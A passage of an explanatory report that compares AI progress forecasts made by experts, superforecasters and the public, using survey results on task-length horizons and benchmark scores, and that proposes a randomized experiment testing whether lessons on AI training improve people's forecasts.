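People's ratings of their own knowledge were a poor predictor of their forecasts. The share expecting expert-level AI was 65% among those who claimed no knowledge, 78% among those who claimed a working knowledge, and 71% among those who called their knowledge advanced or expert. Neither the quiz nor these ratings measured whether people knew how training works.

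### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Many AI experts presumably know how training works. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of April and May 2026. METR estimates how long a human expert would take to do the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. This figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Participants predicted what it would be at the end of 2026 and the year when it would reach eight hours. The last two columns below convert their median answers into doubling times for task length,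 assuming steady growth to the end of the year in question.

| Group | End of 2026 | Eight hours by | Doubling time in 2026 | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 3.2 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 1.7 years |
| Public | 3.0 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 7.8 years |

The three groups nearly agreed about 2026 but disagreed about how sharply progress would slow down afterwards. All three medians imply a large slowdown. The medians come from separate questions, so few individuals may have held exactly these views. Still, it would be odd for so many people to have independent reasons to expect a sudden slowdown in January 2027. More likely, they started from the current figure for the short forecast and from a general impression of difficulty for the long one.

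On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's task length at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year. If task length kept doubling every four months, the rate AISI had calculated from METR's results, it would reach eight hours in late 2026. Even at a third of that rate, it would get there in autumn 2027. The forecasters may still be right about a slowdown, so an early date isn't necessarily accurate.

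Forecasts that people can already check provide better evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress, and says it had found the same with three older tests of maths, general knowledge and reading.

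The programming result is less dramatic than it sounds. The hard part had only 15 problems, so 33% is five problems and 14% is about two. Different models had together already solved three of the problems. Forecasters also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for 2025 with the actual results. The medians were about right on tests of AI research and hard maths, and fairly close on tests of using a computer and fixing software. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, they were 20 percentage points too low. Based on a few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI suggests this was partly because people called the test hard instead of extending the existing trend.

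Someone who understands training could easily make this mistake. They would know why a model might get better at hacking but not how fast, and reading the rate from a graph requires no knowledge of weights. Understanding causes can even make a forecast worse, as may have happened with the slowdown predicted in *METR Time Horizons*.

If forecasting AI depended mainly on detailed knowledge of it, experts should clearly beat superforecasters, who are generalists. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people in 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The questions also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so the overall result may hide a difference on AI. The institute's *What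 did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that it is still unclear how accuracy on short-term forecasts relates to accuracy over five to eight years.

People change their forecasts as they see more progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in 2025, and again nine months later, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Superforecasters who answered both times raised their average rating by 0.39, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. The superforecasters started lower than the experts and still ended slightly below them, so their larger increase may reflect either a better response to evidence or their lower starting point.

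### Lessons that have changed forecasts

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to learn about AI training and then tested whether their AI forecasts improved. The closest evidence comes from lessons about growth and about forecasting in general.

Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast (2020) studied how Americans thought about the spread of the coronavirus in March 2020. People tended to think that cases were growing by a constant amount, when they were multiplying. In two experiments, the researchers instructed some participants to avoid this mistake. Those participants gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and were more willing to support social distancing.

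A similar lesson might help people forecast METR's measure, which has grown by doubling, but it could make other forecasts worse. Someone who had learned to expect everything about AI to double would badly forecast test scores, which can't exceed 100%, and the best score on Epoch AI's index, which has risen by a steady number of points a year.

Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) tested a broader lesson in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments on world politics. The lesson took less than an hour and taught habits such as looking for comparable past cases and averaging different estimates. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to take it or not. Each year, those who took it had Brier scores 6% to 11% lower, which means their forecasts were more accurate. A forecaster who would otherwise have averaged 0.40 would average about 0.36 to 0.38 after the lesson.

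That improvement is modest, but it lasted for months after a very short lesson and appeared in every year of the tournament. The lesson included some general advice about politics but didn't explain in detail why particular governments act as they do. Similarly, looking up past scores may help a beginner predict AI capabilities more than learning how the weights change.

### An experiment that would answer the question

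Researchers could test this by randomly dividing adults into four groups:

- people who spend an hour learning about training, perhaps by training a small model with Pope and Tedre's program
- people who spend an hour on forecasting habits like those that Chang and colleagues taught
- people who read a short warning that AI doesn't find the same things hard as people do, then an unrelated article
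- people who spend the hour reading about the history of computers

The proposed study includes a one-sentence warning because Dreyfuss and Raux's black-box group made better choices without a lesson. If an hour-long lesson on training helps no more than the warning, teachers should use the warning. With about 400 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between any two groups. They would need to recruit more than 1,600 people because some would drop out.

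Before the lesson, just after it and three months later, participants would explain in their own words how a chatbot became able to translate French, and predict whether a particular model will succeed at each of 50 tasks. Researchers should draw the tasks at random from a large collection, so that they can't pick ones that suit their lesson. They should then add some on which the beliefs lead to different predictions, such as a sum too long for anyone to have written down, a request to summarize a book that doesn't exist, or two versions of a puzzle that differ only in the names. They should test the model with its search and calculator switched off and then on, and tell participants which condition applies. If the model is released after participants make their predictions, they can't look up the answers.

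Participants would also forecast the best scores AI would reach on several public tests 6 and 12 months later. These forecasts would be harder to interpret, because if AI improved unusually fast that year, any lesson that raised people's expectations of AI would seem to have made them more accurate. Recruiting more people wouldn't help, because they would all be forecasting the same year.

One solution is to repeat the experiment for several years, in the hope that AI progress is slow in some of them. A quicker one is to ask participants to rank the tests by how much the scores will rise. Adding 20 points to every forecast leaves the ranking unchanged, so general enthusiasm about AI wouldn't help. But a participant who has learned that developers can reward answers a computer can check has a reason to rank coding above writing jokes, and that ranking would be more accurate if coding scores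 did rise more.

Researchers should also compare each person's predictions with their explanation of how the chatbot learned French. The engineering students who learned about emergent processes used the new ideas in far more of their explanations but got only slightly more answers right. If people in this experiment said that abilities come from training but still predicted that a model would fail at whatever they found hard, the lesson would have mainly changed how they talk about AI.
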